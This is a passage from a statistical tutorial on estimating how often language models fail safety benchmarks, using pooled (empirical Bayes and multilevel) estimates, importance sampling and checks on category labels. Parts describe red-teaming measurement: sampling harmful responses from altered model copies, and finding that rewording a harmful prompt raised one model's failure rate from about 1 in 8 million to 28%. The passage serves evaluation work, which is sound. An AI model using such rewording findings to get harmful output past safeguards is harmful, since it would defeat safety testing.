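Their robust interval has the same center as the ordinary one but is wider. They estimate the variance and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of the true values from the data. They then find the distribution with that variance and kurtosis that would make the interval miss most often, and widen the interval until it misses only 5% of the time under that distribution. In simulations with 24 combinations of distribution and noise level, and ten normally distributed observations per item, the robust intervals covered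 at least 91.8% of the true values, while coverage of the ordinary intervals fell as low as 79.2%. When the true values are normal, the robust interval is at most 11.4% wider than the ordinary one, provided that each item's own data get at least 10% of the weight.

With skewed errors and ten observations per unit, the robust intervals contained the true value for as few as 87.8% of units. Counts of rare failures can be even more skewed. Armstrong and colleagues show how to extend the method to other kinds of data, and an evaluator with few trials would need that extension.

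The robust intervals still guarantee coverage only on average across items. Armstrong and colleagues point out that intervals with guaranteed 95% coverage for every item can be at most 15% shorter, on average, than the usual intervals based on each item's data alone. An evaluator who needs a guarantee for one particular prompt therefore gains little from pooling and is better off using the exact binomial limit.

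### Using the data twice

Empirical Bayes uses each item's trials twice, first to help estimate the prior and then to update it. The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley objected to this, and Morris quotes his comment that "there is no one less Bayesian than an empirical Bayesian." *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) restates the objection. A prior should describe what the analyst believed before seeing the data. If the analyst chooses it afterward, the result is not a coherent posterior, and it changes when the analyst estimates the prior by matching moments instead of by maximum likelihood. The intervals are also too narrow because they ignore uncertainty about the prior.

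Lindley and John Deely proposed a remedy in 1981. The analyst puts a further prior on the unknown parameters, here $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and averages over their posterior distribution instead of plugging in one estimate:

$$P(p_i \mid \text{data}) = \int P(p_i \mid x_i, \alpha, \beta)\; dP(\alpha, \beta \mid \text{data}).$$

This is *full hierarchical Bayes*. Polson and colleagues argue that modern computing has made it so easy to compute that there is little reason to use the empirical Bayes shortcut. They also endorse the statistician I. J. Good's view that empirical Bayes approximates the full calculation. The approximation is accurate when there are many groups that determine the prior's parameters precisely, and can be poor when there are only a few.

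Greenshtein and Ritov treat the prior as the actual distribution of the rates across the collection, which a frequentist can estimate like any other unknown quantity, and they reject the premise that empirical Bayes is an attempt at Bayesian inference. Frequentists already make intervals for random quantities, such as the next observation in a regression. Greenshtein and Ritov would judge such a method by its average coverage over the items, and they accept using the data twice if the method meets that standard.

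For an evaluation with thousands of items and a two-parameter prior, the two sides will usually get almost the same numbers. Averaging over $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would not fix the estimate for the dangerous item, because every prior it averages over is still a beta distribution. Leaving the item's own trials out of the fit would make the estimate worse. The other 999 items have no spread in their failure rates, so the analyst would pool completely and estimate 2% however often the dangerous item failed.

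### Choosing an estimate for the task

The posterior mean is the best estimate under squared error, but many evaluators want to minimize something else. Suppose an underestimate is $c$ times as bad per percentage point as an overestimate. The best estimate is then the $c/(1+c)$ quantile of the posterior distribution.

For a Qwen prompt that passed all five trials, the fitted prior gives a posterior mean of 0.8%. If underestimates and overestimates are penalized equally, the best estimate is the posterior median, which is practically zero. If underestimates are penalized nine times as heavily, the best estimate is 1.1%, and at nineteen times it is 4.3%. These figures use a prior fitted by the ordinary methods. *Efficient Empirical Bayes prediction under check loss using Asymptotic Risk Estimates* (2015) shows that for such penalties, choosing the amount of pooling by maximum likelihood or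 the method of moments is not generally optimal, even in very large collections.

The guarantee behind James–Stein shrinkage also weakens when some items matter more than others. According to Morris, it already fails if the error on one item counts twice as much as the average of the others.

Counting the items above a threshold requires another calculation. Morris asked whether Ty Cobb, who batted over .400 in three seasons, ever had an underlying ability of .400, and pooled his 24 seasons toward a smooth career curve. The highest estimate was .392, for 1911, and the probability that Cobb was a true .400 hitter was at most 34% in any single season. Yet the probability that he was one in at least one season was 88%, assuming the seasons were independent.

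The same thing happens with the 4,923 Qwen prompts that passed all five trials. Each has an estimated failure rate of 0.8%, so an evaluator who counts the estimates above 1% will find none. But each prompt has about a 10% chance of a true rate above 1%, and adding up these probabilities gives the correct expected number of such prompts, about 500.

An evaluator looking for the worst items can rank them by estimated failure rate or by the chance that the true rate exceeds some threshold. Pooling with a common prior can change the items' order only if they have different numbers of trials. Under Qwen's prior, a prompt with 30 failures in 100 trials has an estimated rate of 30%, and a prompt with one failure in five has 19%. But the second prompt has about a 5% chance of having a true failure rate above 50%, and the first has almost none. Someone searching for prompts that usually fail should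 retest the second one first.

### Items chosen for their results

The items with the highest observed failure rates have high rates partly by chance, so their raw rates are too high on average. A correct prior removes this bias. The posterior mean for items with five failures in five trials is then their average true failure rate, even if the evaluator chose them because they failed so often. If the prior is wrong, the evaluator may be selecting the items with the worst estimates.

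Intervals are harder to repair. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (Hoff and Tokdar, 2025) considers a study that singles out the school with the most extreme test results. The county superintendent may be satisfied with an interval that is right 95% of the time, averaged over whichever school the study selects, but a school's staff will want to know how often the interval is right when the study selects *their* school. For normal measurements, Hoff and Tokdar prove that any interval guaranteed to be right 95% of the time when a given school is selected has infinite expected width. They propose an empirical Bayes interval that comes close to this guarantee over a plausible range of true values, but it is wider than intervals that are right only on average over selections.

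Intervals for failure rates can't be infinitely wide, since the rates lie between 0 and 1, but it is still simpler for an evaluator to run 100 new trials on each of the 50 worst-looking items, which takes 5,000 responses. If the evaluator uses only the new trials, the selection introduces no bias, and the standard error for each item is at most 5 percentage points.

### Rates far below 1/n

Five trials without a failure are 99.95% as likely if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 as they are if it is zero. The trials therefore barely change how plausible the two rates were relative to each other under the prior.

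When failure rates are this low, a pooled estimate depends mostly on the tail of the prior. For Gemma, one of the two priors described earlier implies that a typical clean prompt practically never fails, and the other implies that it fails once in 4,000 trials.

### Measuring rare failures directly

Ordinary sampling is expensive at these rates. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 50% takes 40,000 trials of a single item. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with *importance sampling*. They sample responses from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration:

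$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_j)}{Q(y_j)}\,h(y_j).$$

Here $P(y_j)$ and $Q(y_j)$ are the probabilities of response $y_j$ under the original model and the altered copy, and $h(y_j)$ is 1 if the judge labels the response a failure and 0 otherwise. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful response, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

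Angell and colleagues first showed how many prompts a model fails on only rarely. They gave 313 harmful prompts to five open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 1.6% of the prompts when it gave one response to each, always choosing the most likely next word. With 10,000 random samples per prompt, it failed at least once on 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

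Importance sampling generally matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and it could estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. An item that fails at that rate has a 95% chance of showing no failures in 500 ordinary samples. But the comparison left out prompts that never failed in 10,000 ordinary samples, which were 26% of the prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 82% for Olmo, so the method's accuracy is least certain for the rarest failures. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a very reliable judge. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a judge that misreads one safe response in 1,000 would produce about ten false failures for each real one.

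A precise failure rate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the prompts in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. On one prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated failure rate was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies even rarer events, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It measures how often a very small model (one to four layers) picks a particular next token when its input is random, which is not the failure rate of a fixed prompt. The method breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. For example, nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten give a probability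 of one in a billion.

Two older methods that search for inputs often returned exactly zero for the rarest events. A third, called QLD, usually gave estimates that were too high. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method had the lowest error on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates counted much more, because it mostly overestimated. The reference values are also uncertain for events this rare. They come from 4.3 billion random inputs, among which an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times, giving a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a certificate of safety.

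Direct estimates could also improve the pooled ones. Importance sampling on 200 randomly chosen clean prompts, with 500 responses each, would take 100,000 responses. For a model like Gemma, the results could show whether most clean prompts fail about once in 4,000 trials or practically never. The analyst could then fit the lower tail of the prior to measurements instead of assuming its shape.

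## How category and difficulty labels break exchangeability

Every pooled estimate so far depends only on an item's own counts and a prior shared by all items. Two items with no failures in ten trials get the same estimate, even if one is a request for bomb-making instructions and the other a request for a limerick. An evaluator who can read the prompts, or has their category or difficulty labels, may have good reason to expect the model to fail more often on the first.

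### When a label matters

A label matters when the distribution of failure rates differs between its values. Let $G_z$ be the distribution among items with label $z$. The best estimate for such an item after $x$ failures is

$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid x, z] = \frac{\int p\, f(x \mid p)\, dG_z(p)}{\int f(x \mid p)\, dG_z(p)}.$$

If $G_z$ is the same for every label $z$, an evaluator can ignore the label. If $G_z$ differs between labels, the items are at best conditionally exchangeable, so the evaluator can shuffle them only within a label.

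Unequal failure rates alone don't break exchangeability. Suppose a model always fails on 5% of items and never on the rest, and the label only records whether an item's number is odd or even. The model will then always fail on about 5% of the items in each group, so the pooled estimate is right for both.

Category labels can break exchangeability even when the categories have the same average failure rate. Suppose the failure rates in one category follow Beta(5, 95) and those in another follow Beta(0.05, 0.95). Both average 5%, but nearly every item in the first category fails about 5% of the time, while most items in the second almost never fail and a few nearly always do. After one failure in five trials, the best estimate of an item's failure rate is 5.7% in the first category and 17.5% in the second.

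Whether a label breaks exchangeability can depend on the model being tested. A difficulty label based on what people find hard may predict poorly which items a language model fails, and the same label may be informative for some models but not others.

### A safe group and a risky group in one pool

Suppose a label marks 900 of 1,000 test items as safe and 100 as risky, and each item has ten trials. The safe items' failure rates follow Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%, and the risky items' rates follow Beta(4, 6), with a mean of 40%. An analyst who ignores the label fits one beta distribution to all 1,000 items. The combined rates have a mean of 4.9% and a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points, and the beta distribution that matches both is about Beta(0.094, 1.83).

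After $x$ failures, the pooled estimate is $(0.094+x)/11.92$. The correct estimate is $(1+x)/110$ for a safe item and $(4+x)/20$ for a risky one.

| Failures in 10 | Safe items | Risky items | Pooled estimate | Correct if safe | Correct if risky | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 817 | 3 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 76 | 9 | 9% | 1.8% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 18% | 2.7% | 30% | 21% |
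| 3 | 0 or 1 | 17 | 26% | 3.6% | 35% | 34% |

A risky item with no failures gets an estimate of 0.8%, although such items fail 20% of the time on average. A safe item with one failure gets 9%, five times the correct figure.

Part of the second error comes from the shape of the beta distribution. Items with one failure have an average failure rate of 4.2%, so a prior with a more flexible shape would lower the estimate from 9% to about that figure. But a single prior gives the same estimate to every item with the same count, and 4.2% would still be more than twice the correct figure for a safe item and a sixth of the correct figure for a risky one.

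The pooled estimate for items with no failures is nevertheless nearly right on average, because 817 of the roughly 821 such items are safe. If the evaluator runs ten more trials on each of these items, the pooled estimates predict 65 failures and about 81 will occur, give or take 10. Chance could easily explain that gap. Over the whole collection, the pooled estimates predict 490 failures in 10,000 new trials, exactly the expected number.

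The pooled estimates predict 147 failures among the safe items, where about 90 occur, and 343 among the risky items, where about 400 occur. These errors cancel in the total, so the evaluator sees them only by counting the two groups separately.

They can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the evaluator concludes that every item with no failures has a failure rate below 5%. This is correct for 99.2% of those items, but for only 1.3% of the risky ones.

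Someone who can't see the label could object to the pooled estimates only because of the shape of the prior. The estimates are slightly more accurate than the raw rates in both groups, because an item's own trials still get 84% of the weight. The typical error falls from 3.1 to 2.7 percentage points for safe items and from 14.8 to 13.8 for risky ones. Pooling becomes a problem when an evaluator knows that an item is risky and still reports the pooled estimate of 0.8%. This would happen less often with more trials, since only about one risky item in 44,000 would show no failures in 100 trials.

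### Small hospitals and the national average

The US health insurance program Medicare made the same mistake on its public website Hospital Compare, which reports the share of each hospital's heart attack patients who die within 30 days. Some hospitals treat only a few such patients a year, so their raw death rates are very noisy. Medicare's statistical model adjusted for how sick the patients were, then shrank each hospital's rate toward the national average, most strongly for the smallest hospitals.

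Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) checked the model against claims for 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals. The model significantly underestimated the average death rate at small hospitals, and adding the number of heart attack patients a hospital treats significantly improved the predictions. Earlier research had found that patients tend to fare worse at hospitals that treat few cases. The model could not represent this pattern because it drew every hospital's effect from the same distribution.

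George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, examined the problem using newer data on 377,615 patients. They fitted their models to the first two years and kept the last six months for testing. For the test, they took all 1,302 patients at the fifth of hospitals with the fewest cases and matched each to five similar patients at the fifth with the most cases. The matching mattered because the patients at small hospitals were older (84 on average, versus 78) and sicker.

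| 30-day death rate | Small hospitals | Matched patients at large hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted, one national average | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted, average depends on hospital volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The standard error of the observed rate at small hospitals is about 1.2 points, so chance can't explain a shortfall of 5.2 points. The model with one national average pulled the two groups toward each other, just as the pooled prior did with the safe and risky items. George and colleagues also found that hospital effects varied more among small hospitals than among large ones, so both the average and the spread depended on volume.

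They ask whether the model's prediction that small hospitals are close to average comes from the data or from an assumption, and conclude that the prediction is wrong. Checking hospitals one at a time could not have revealed the error, because a hospital with three patients provides almost no evidence against any prediction. But small hospitals as a group treat enough patients to reveal it. Similarly, test items with few trials can show an error as a group that no single item could.

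George and colleagues also argue that shrinkage can do harm, contrary to common belief. Stein's theorem guarantees a lower total error under special conditions, but not that the estimates for small hospitals are right on average.

### When to combine tests

Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, asks when an analyst with thousands of tests should analyze them together and when to separate them. His main example compares brain scans of six dyslexic children with scans of six other children at 15,443 locations. At each location, a z-value measures the difference between the two groups in standard errors. Efron applied a standard procedure that aims to keep false findings below 10% of those it reports. When he analyzed the whole brain together, the procedure reported differences at 198 locations, nine of them in the back half. When he analyzed each half separately, it reported 281 in the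 front and none in the back. The combined analysis had missed findings in the front and included doubtful ones in the back.

Efron derives an exact relation between the combined and separate answers. Let $\text{fdr}(z)$ be the probability that a location with value $z$ has no real difference, and $\text{fdr}_A(z)$ the same probability for a location in class $A$. Then

$$\text{fdr}_A(z) = \text{fdr}(z)\cdot\frac{P(A \mid z,\ \text{no difference})}{P(A \mid z)}.$$

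This is Bayes' rule, and it holds for any yes-or-no property. In the two-group example, if the property is a failure rate below 5%, 99.2% of the items with no failures have it. Risky items make up 0.4% of the items with no failures, but only 0.005% of those that also have a rate below 5%. Dividing the second share by the first gives 0.013, and multiplying 99.2% by this ratio shows that only 1.3% of the risky items with no failures have a rate below 5%.

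Separating the groups isn't always right either. The z-values in the front half were higher across their whole range, not only at the top. When Efron estimated a separate baseline for each half, the combined and separate probabilities nearly agreed for large z-values in the front (the ratio was 0.94). He then analyzed the 1,956 locations around the peak with their own baseline and found no significant differences. The shift may have been a real difference between the children across that whole region, or a bias in the scanner. Efron argues that an analyst shouldn't single out the highest values there in either case. In *Simultaneous Testing of Grouped Hypotheses*, Cai considers both pooled and separate analyses inefficient ways to use information about groups.

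### Trial numbers that depend on the failure rate

A hospital's volume is both a label and the number of trials behind its observed rate. Pooling uses the number of trials to decide how far to move an estimate, on the assumption that this number is otherwise unrelated to the failure rate. When that assumption fails, pooling moves the items with few trials the most, and in the wrong direction.

This can easily happen in an AI evaluation, because long tasks with tools cost more per trial than short prompts and may also fail more often. Suppose 500 short prompts fail 2% of the time on average and get 20 trials each, while 500 long tasks fail 30% of the time on average and get two trials each. The aggregate failure rate is 4.5%, because most of the trials come from short prompts. If an analyst shrinks every item's estimate toward that figure by adding four hypothetical trials at that rate, the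 long tasks get an average estimate of 13%, less than half their true average. The short prompts' average only moves from 2% to 2.4%.

An evaluator can add trials to an item because of its earlier results without changing how the failure rates are estimated. The probability of the whole record is the probability of the results given the failure rates, multiplied by the probability of the evaluator's choices given the results so far. The second factor doesn't contain the failure rates, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. But if the evaluator adds trials because the prompt looks dangerous, the number of trials depends on information outside the results and acts as a label.

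Even in the harmless case, the evaluator shouldn't use the aggregate failure rate as the prior mean. Suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 items once each, 50 fail, and the evaluator reruns those 50 nineteen more times each. If the reruns fail 25% of the time, the aggregate rate rises from 5% to about 15%, although the average item failure rate is still 5%. The beta-binomial fit described earlier avoids this error.

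Missing results can also make an item's number of trials depend on its difficulty. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from language models and could read a verdict in 94.2% of them. If unreadable verdicts are more common on difficult items, dropping them leaves those items with fewer trials. Zhang and Martinez therefore repeated the calculation with the unreadable verdicts counted as positive and then as negative. A judge's estimated total error rate (the sum of its two error rates) changed by at most 6.1 percentage points. An evaluator can do the same with responses that end in a server error or a time-out.

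### Judge errors that differ by category

Greenshtein and Ritov list two conditions for exchangeable problems. The order of the problems must carry no information, and an observation must depend on its parameter in the same way in every problem. Category labels can violate the first condition. A judge who makes more mistakes in some categories violates the second if the evaluator wants to estimate the model's true failure rate rather than the rate the judge reports.

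Let $r_i$ be the real failure rate of item $i$. In category $z$, let $a_z$ be the share of acceptable responses that the judge wrongly marks as failures, and $b_z$ the share of failures that the judge misses. The rate that the trials measure is then

$$p_i = a_z + (1 - a_z - b_z)\, r_i.$$

Suppose the model's true failure rate is 1% on both fraud prompts and medical prompts, and the judge misses 10% of failures in both categories. If the judge wrongly marks as failures 0.5% of acceptable responses to fraud prompts and 8% of those to medical prompts, the measured failure rates are 1.4% and 8.8%. The category label then predicts the measured results very well, even though the model fails equally often in both categories. Efron's data has the same ambiguity, because a difference there could be real or could come from a biased scanner.

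Judge errors can also hide a real difference between categories. If the model fails 5% of the time in one category and the judge misses 70% of those failures, the measured rate is 1.5%. An evaluator who checks only the judged results will find no difference between this category and one where the model fails 1.5% of the time and the judge makes no errors.

Zhang and Martinez show that a judge's errors depend strongly on the item, so asking the judge again mostly repeats the same mistake. Seven open-weight models judged whether a response to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item, under three prompts. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, repeated judgments of one item were so strongly correlated that ten of them contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, even among items with the same correct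 verdict. A standard method that treats the ten judgments as independent gave 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted responses that missed the value calculated from human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset.

A difficulty label helps only a little here. In one condition, the judges also rated each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. Items with higher ratings tended to have more errors, but the rating explained at most 35% of the extra variation in errors between items, and less than 15% for four of the six judges for which the comparison was possible. An evaluator who estimates one error rate per difficulty level would still miss most of that variation.

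These judges checked answers, but the 200 AIR-Bench responses with human scores give limited evidence about judging harm. The human scorer agreed with all 12 of the judge's "harmful" labels, but considered 17 of the 77 responses that the judge had labeled as non-refusals to be fully safe. False alarms may therefore be most common in categories where the model often answers without clearly refusing. Broadwater and Broadwater acknowledge that their sample is too small for reliable error rates by category.

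A useful sample would need to be much larger. To measure a false-alarm rate of 5% with a standard error of 2 points, an evaluator needs human labels for about 120 acceptable responses in a category. For AIR-Bench's 16 broad risk categories, that comes to about 1,900 responses.

### Checking whether the groups differ

The simplest check compares the average failure rates of the categories. Some variation between them is due to chance, so the evaluator has to subtract it. With $K$ categories, let $\bar{y}_k$ be the average observed rate in category $k$, $\bar{y}$ the average of these averages, $N_k$ the number of items in the category and $s_k^2$ the variance of their observed rates. The estimated variance between the true category averages is

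$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{s_k^2}{N_k}.$$

To test whether $\tau^2$ differs from zero, the evaluator can shuffle the labels among the items a thousand times and recalculate $\hat\tau^2$ each time. If the items are exchangeable, every assignment of labels is equally likely, so the value from the real labels should be typical of the shuffled values. When items have different numbers of trials, the evaluator should shuffle labels only among items with the same number.

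Shuffling also works for other measures of difference. The share of items with no failures can distinguish categories with the same average failure rate but different spreads. In the earlier example, where both categories average 5%, that share is 78% in one and 89% in the other after five trials.

Lin and colleagues tested six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, and found large differences in accuracy between subjects. Qwen3 8B answered 45.0% of the questions correctly in its worst subject and 93.8% in its best, and Gemma 2 9B ranged from 39.0% to 95.3%. The standard deviation of accuracy across subjects was between 10 and 17 points for all six models, while chance alone would produce about 3 points for a subject of average size.

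These differences make the overall score less certain as a measure of general ability. If all questions were independent, the 95% interval for the average subject score would extend 0.7 to 0.8 points on either side. In Lin and colleagues' model, which treats the subjects as a sample from a wider population, it extends 3.3 to 5.3 points, partly because the model uses a conservative bound.

The differences do little harm if the evaluator only wants to estimate the full benchmark score from a random subset of questions, because random selection includes each subject in rough proportion to its share of the benchmark. For a random subset of 5,000 questions, Lin and colleagues guarantee with 95% probability that the score lies within 1.54 points of the full score.

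#### Split-half correlation

Subjects can also differ by chance in one set of questions, so Lin and colleagues checked whether the differences were stable. They randomly split each subject's questions into two halves and calculated a model's accuracy on each half. They then correlated the two accuracies across the subjects in a domain, such as the humanities, and averaged the correlation over 500 random splits. The averages ranged from 0.66 to 0.95, depending on the model and the domain, so a subject that was hard in one half was usually hard in the other.

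An evaluator can test whether the categories in a safety benchmark differ by splitting the items of each category into halves. If the categories do differ, pooling across them is a problem. Splitting the trials of each item into halves tests whether items differ, which is not a problem in itself. Lin and colleagues could do only the first split, because each model answered each question once.

#### Calibration on new trials

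The most direct check follows George and colleagues' test. The evaluator fits the prior to one batch of trials, estimates every item's failure rate, runs a new batch on the same items, and compares the predicted and observed numbers of failures within each category. In the two-group example, ten new trials per item are enough to show that the pooled prior is wrong. The risky items produce about 57 more failures than predicted, compared with random variation of only about 20.

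It helps to divide each category further by the result of the first batch, because the estimates are worst for the three or so risky items with no failures in ten trials. In another 30 trials, the pooled estimates predict a total of 0.2 failures for these items, but about six will occur. An error that large can be detected with only a few items.

### What a passed check leaves open

A split-half check may miss a real difference between categories because there is too little data. Suppose a benchmark has 18 categories with 50 items each. The true category averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the observed item rates within a category have a standard deviation of 20 points. Splitting each category in half leaves 25 items per half, so each half's average has a standard error of 4 points. The expected correlation between halves is $9/(9+16) = 0.36$, with a standard error of about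 0.2 for 18 categories. An evaluator could therefore get a correlation near zero and wrongly conclude that the categories are alike.

Categories can differ in ways that their failure counts don't show. Suppose one category has the same composition as the earlier collection A, and another the same as B. Comparing their counts after two trials per item cannot distinguish them, even though the best estimates for their items differ. New trials on the items the model failed once would reveal the difference.

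The label may also be too coarse. MMLU's science and technology domain, for example, contains both college biology and college mathematics. Lin and colleagues note that biology relies more on factual knowledge and mathematics more on symbolic reasoning, so a model that is relatively good at one may be relatively bad at the other. They stress that their checks test only some consequences of exchangeability within a domain and can't prove it. A single category of a safety benchmark may also be too coarse, because some prompts may be worded in a way that makes failure much more likely.

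### Prompts with equal counts

Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether the wording of a prompt helps predict failures that didn't appear in five trials. They used the AIR-Bench prompts that had passed all five trials. The beta-binomial method can't distinguish between these prompts.

They represented each prompt by an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that captures its meaning, and by 35 simple features of the text, such as its length, readability and number of negations. They then trained a set of decision trees to predict failures in the five-trial run. They put all prompts with the same intent either in the training data or in the held-out data, so that the trees were not tested on prompts similar to the training prompts. They did not use the 150-trial run for training. They then ranked the clean prompts by predicted risk and counted how many in the top tenth failed at least once in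 150 trials.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts that later failed | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Top tenth by predicted risk | 40.8% (201 of 493) | 7.1% (40 of 561) |
| Ratio, with 95% interval | 2.54 (2.30–2.81) | 1.87 (1.34–2.36) |
| Ratio using benchmark metadata only | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The clean prompts are therefore not exchangeable for anyone who can read them. Their text separated them better than the benchmark's own metadata did, even though the metadata include the risk categories. This may be partly because the metadata also record each prompt's intent, which can't help with intents absent from the training data. Still, an evaluator who pooled only within the official categories would probably have missed much of the difference between prompts.

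A much simpler method did almost as well. It ranked the clean prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had failed, and gave ratios of 2.40 for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma.

Which features were useful depended on the model. The 35 text features alone gave a ratio of 2.48 for Qwen but only 1.12 for Gemma. Choosing the longest prompts first was worse than a random choice for Qwen (0.82) and clearly better for Gemma (1.64). An evaluator therefore can't assume that a label that was harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

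The ranking is a limited guide to individual prompts. Its top tenth left out three quarters of the clean Qwen prompts that later failed and more than four fifths of the Gemma ones. Broadwater and Broadwater don't treat the scores as estimates of failure rates. Their intervals are also probably too narrow, because they don't account for the uncertainty from training the trees or the similarity between prompts with the same intent. There is little evidence from StrongREJECT, a smaller benchmark of 313 harmful prompts. Without a safety instruction, the top tenth contained only 3 of the 21 clean prompts that later failed, a ratio of 1.41.

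The same automated judge scored both the short and the long run. If it tends to misread responses to certain kinds of prompts, the trees can learn to predict its mistakes, and the long run will seem to confirm those predictions. Human labels for a few hundred responses to top-ranked prompts would help show how much of the ratio comes from the model and how much from the judge's mistakes.

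## Pooling that uses the labels

An evaluator who doubts that all items are exchangeable can fit a separate prior for each category and apply Bayes' rule within it. This works well for the earlier collection of 900 safe items and 100 risky ones, because the smaller group has enough items to estimate roughly how its failure rates vary, but many benchmark categories are much smaller.

### Separate priors and small categories

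Greenshtein and Ritov describe a trade-off in how finely to split a collection. Finer groups lower the ideal error, which is the error of someone who knows the true distribution of rates in every group. But an evaluator has to estimate each group's prior from the items in it, so no group can be very small. If each item is its own group, the correct prior puts all its weight on the item's true rate and the ideal error is zero, though learning that prior is the same problem as learning the rate.

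Suppose a category has ten items with ten trials each, and the items' true failure rates have a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The noise in each observed rate is also about 15 points, so the ideal weight on an item's own trials is 50%. The estimated category average has a standard error of nearly 7 points. The estimated spread is even less certain, because the variance of ten observed rates has a relative standard error of 47%. In typical runs, the moment formula gives an item's own trials a weight anywhere between zero and about 70%. In roughly one run in six, the estimated spread is zero and all ten items get the same estimate.

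Suppose a benchmark has many categories like this one, and the category averages have a standard deviation of 10 points. The next table gives each method's average squared error as a percentage of the raw rates' error. The calculations treat the rates as approximately normal and use the James–Stein formula for the separate priors.

| Method | 10 items per category | 100 items per category |
|---|---|---|
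| One prior for all items | 59% | 59% |
| Separate prior for each category | 65% | 52% |
| Multilevel model | 53% | 50% |
| Each category's true prior known | 50% | 50% |

With ten items per category, using a separate prior for each category is less accurate than ignoring the labels unless the category averages have a standard deviation above about 14 points. With 100 items per category, a standard deviation of 4 points is enough. About two thirds of the excess error with ten items comes from estimating how much to pool, and the rest comes from estimating the category average.

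### Multilevel models

A *multilevel model* (or hierarchical model) pools twice. It shrinks each item's estimated failure rate toward its category's average, and each category's average toward the average of all categories. It takes the failure counts and one category label per item, and estimates a failure rate for every item and category.

Let $y_i$ be the observed rate of item $i$, $\bar{y}_k$ the average observed rate of the $N_k$ items in category $k$, and $\bar{y}$ the average over categories. As before, $\tau^2$ is the variance between the true category averages, $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the true item rates within a category, and $v/n$ is the noise in one item's observed rate. The estimate for the category average is

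$$\hat{m}_k = \lambda_k\,\bar{y}_k + (1-\lambda_k)\,\bar{y}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + (\sigma^2 + v/n)/N_k},$$

and the estimate for the item is

$$\hat{p}_i = w\,y_i + (1-w)\,\hat{m}_k, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + v/n}.$$

In the ten-item example, $\lambda_k$ is 0.69 and $w$ is 0.5. Suppose the overall average is 40%, one category averages 60%, and an item in that category fails twice in ten trials. The model moves the category average to 54% and estimates the item's failure rate at 37%. A separate prior with the correct spread would give 40%, and a single prior for the whole benchmark would give 28%. In a category with only two items, $\lambda_k$ falls to 0.31, so the model's estimate of the category average depends mostly on the other categories.

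The model does better than separate priors because every category contributes to the estimates of $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$. Dennis Lindley and Adrian Smith published a general Bayesian theory of such models in 1972. A year later, in *Combining Possibly Related Estimation Problems*, Efron and Morris asked whether to shrink two sets of parameters separately or together, and found compromises that are usually better than either.

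These formulas assume that item rates vary by the same amount in every category. Real benchmarks can violate this assumption even when the categories have similar averages. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two tasks from the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with questions about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The tested models averaged about 83% on both. On the table task, however, their answers to any one question were more consistent, and the questions differed more from one another. The two tasks therefore need different values of $w$. An analyst can let $\sigma^2$ vary between categories and shrink those variances toward one another too, but this requires more items.

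### Predicting the prior mean from covariates

Besides category labels, an evaluator may know other covariates, such as a prompt's length, its wording or how other models responded to it. Most combinations of these occur only once, but a regression can use them to make a prediction $m(z_i)$ for each item, which replaces the category average. In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot used a linear regression in this way to estimate incomes in small places from census data.

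Ignatiadis and Wager (2019), in *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation*, extend the idea to any prediction method. They illustrate it with movie ratings. With more than 50,000 reviews, the average rating of *Pulp Fiction* needs no help, but *Urban Justice* had fewer than 20, so its genre, length and cast are useful additional evidence. For failure rates, their formula is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{A}{A+s^2}\,y_i + \frac{s^2}{A+s^2}\,m(z_i),$$

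where $s^2$ is the noise variance of the observed rate and $A$ is the variance of the true rates around the prediction. The method has five steps:

1. Split the items at random into two halves.
2. Train a model on the first half to predict observed rates from the covariates.
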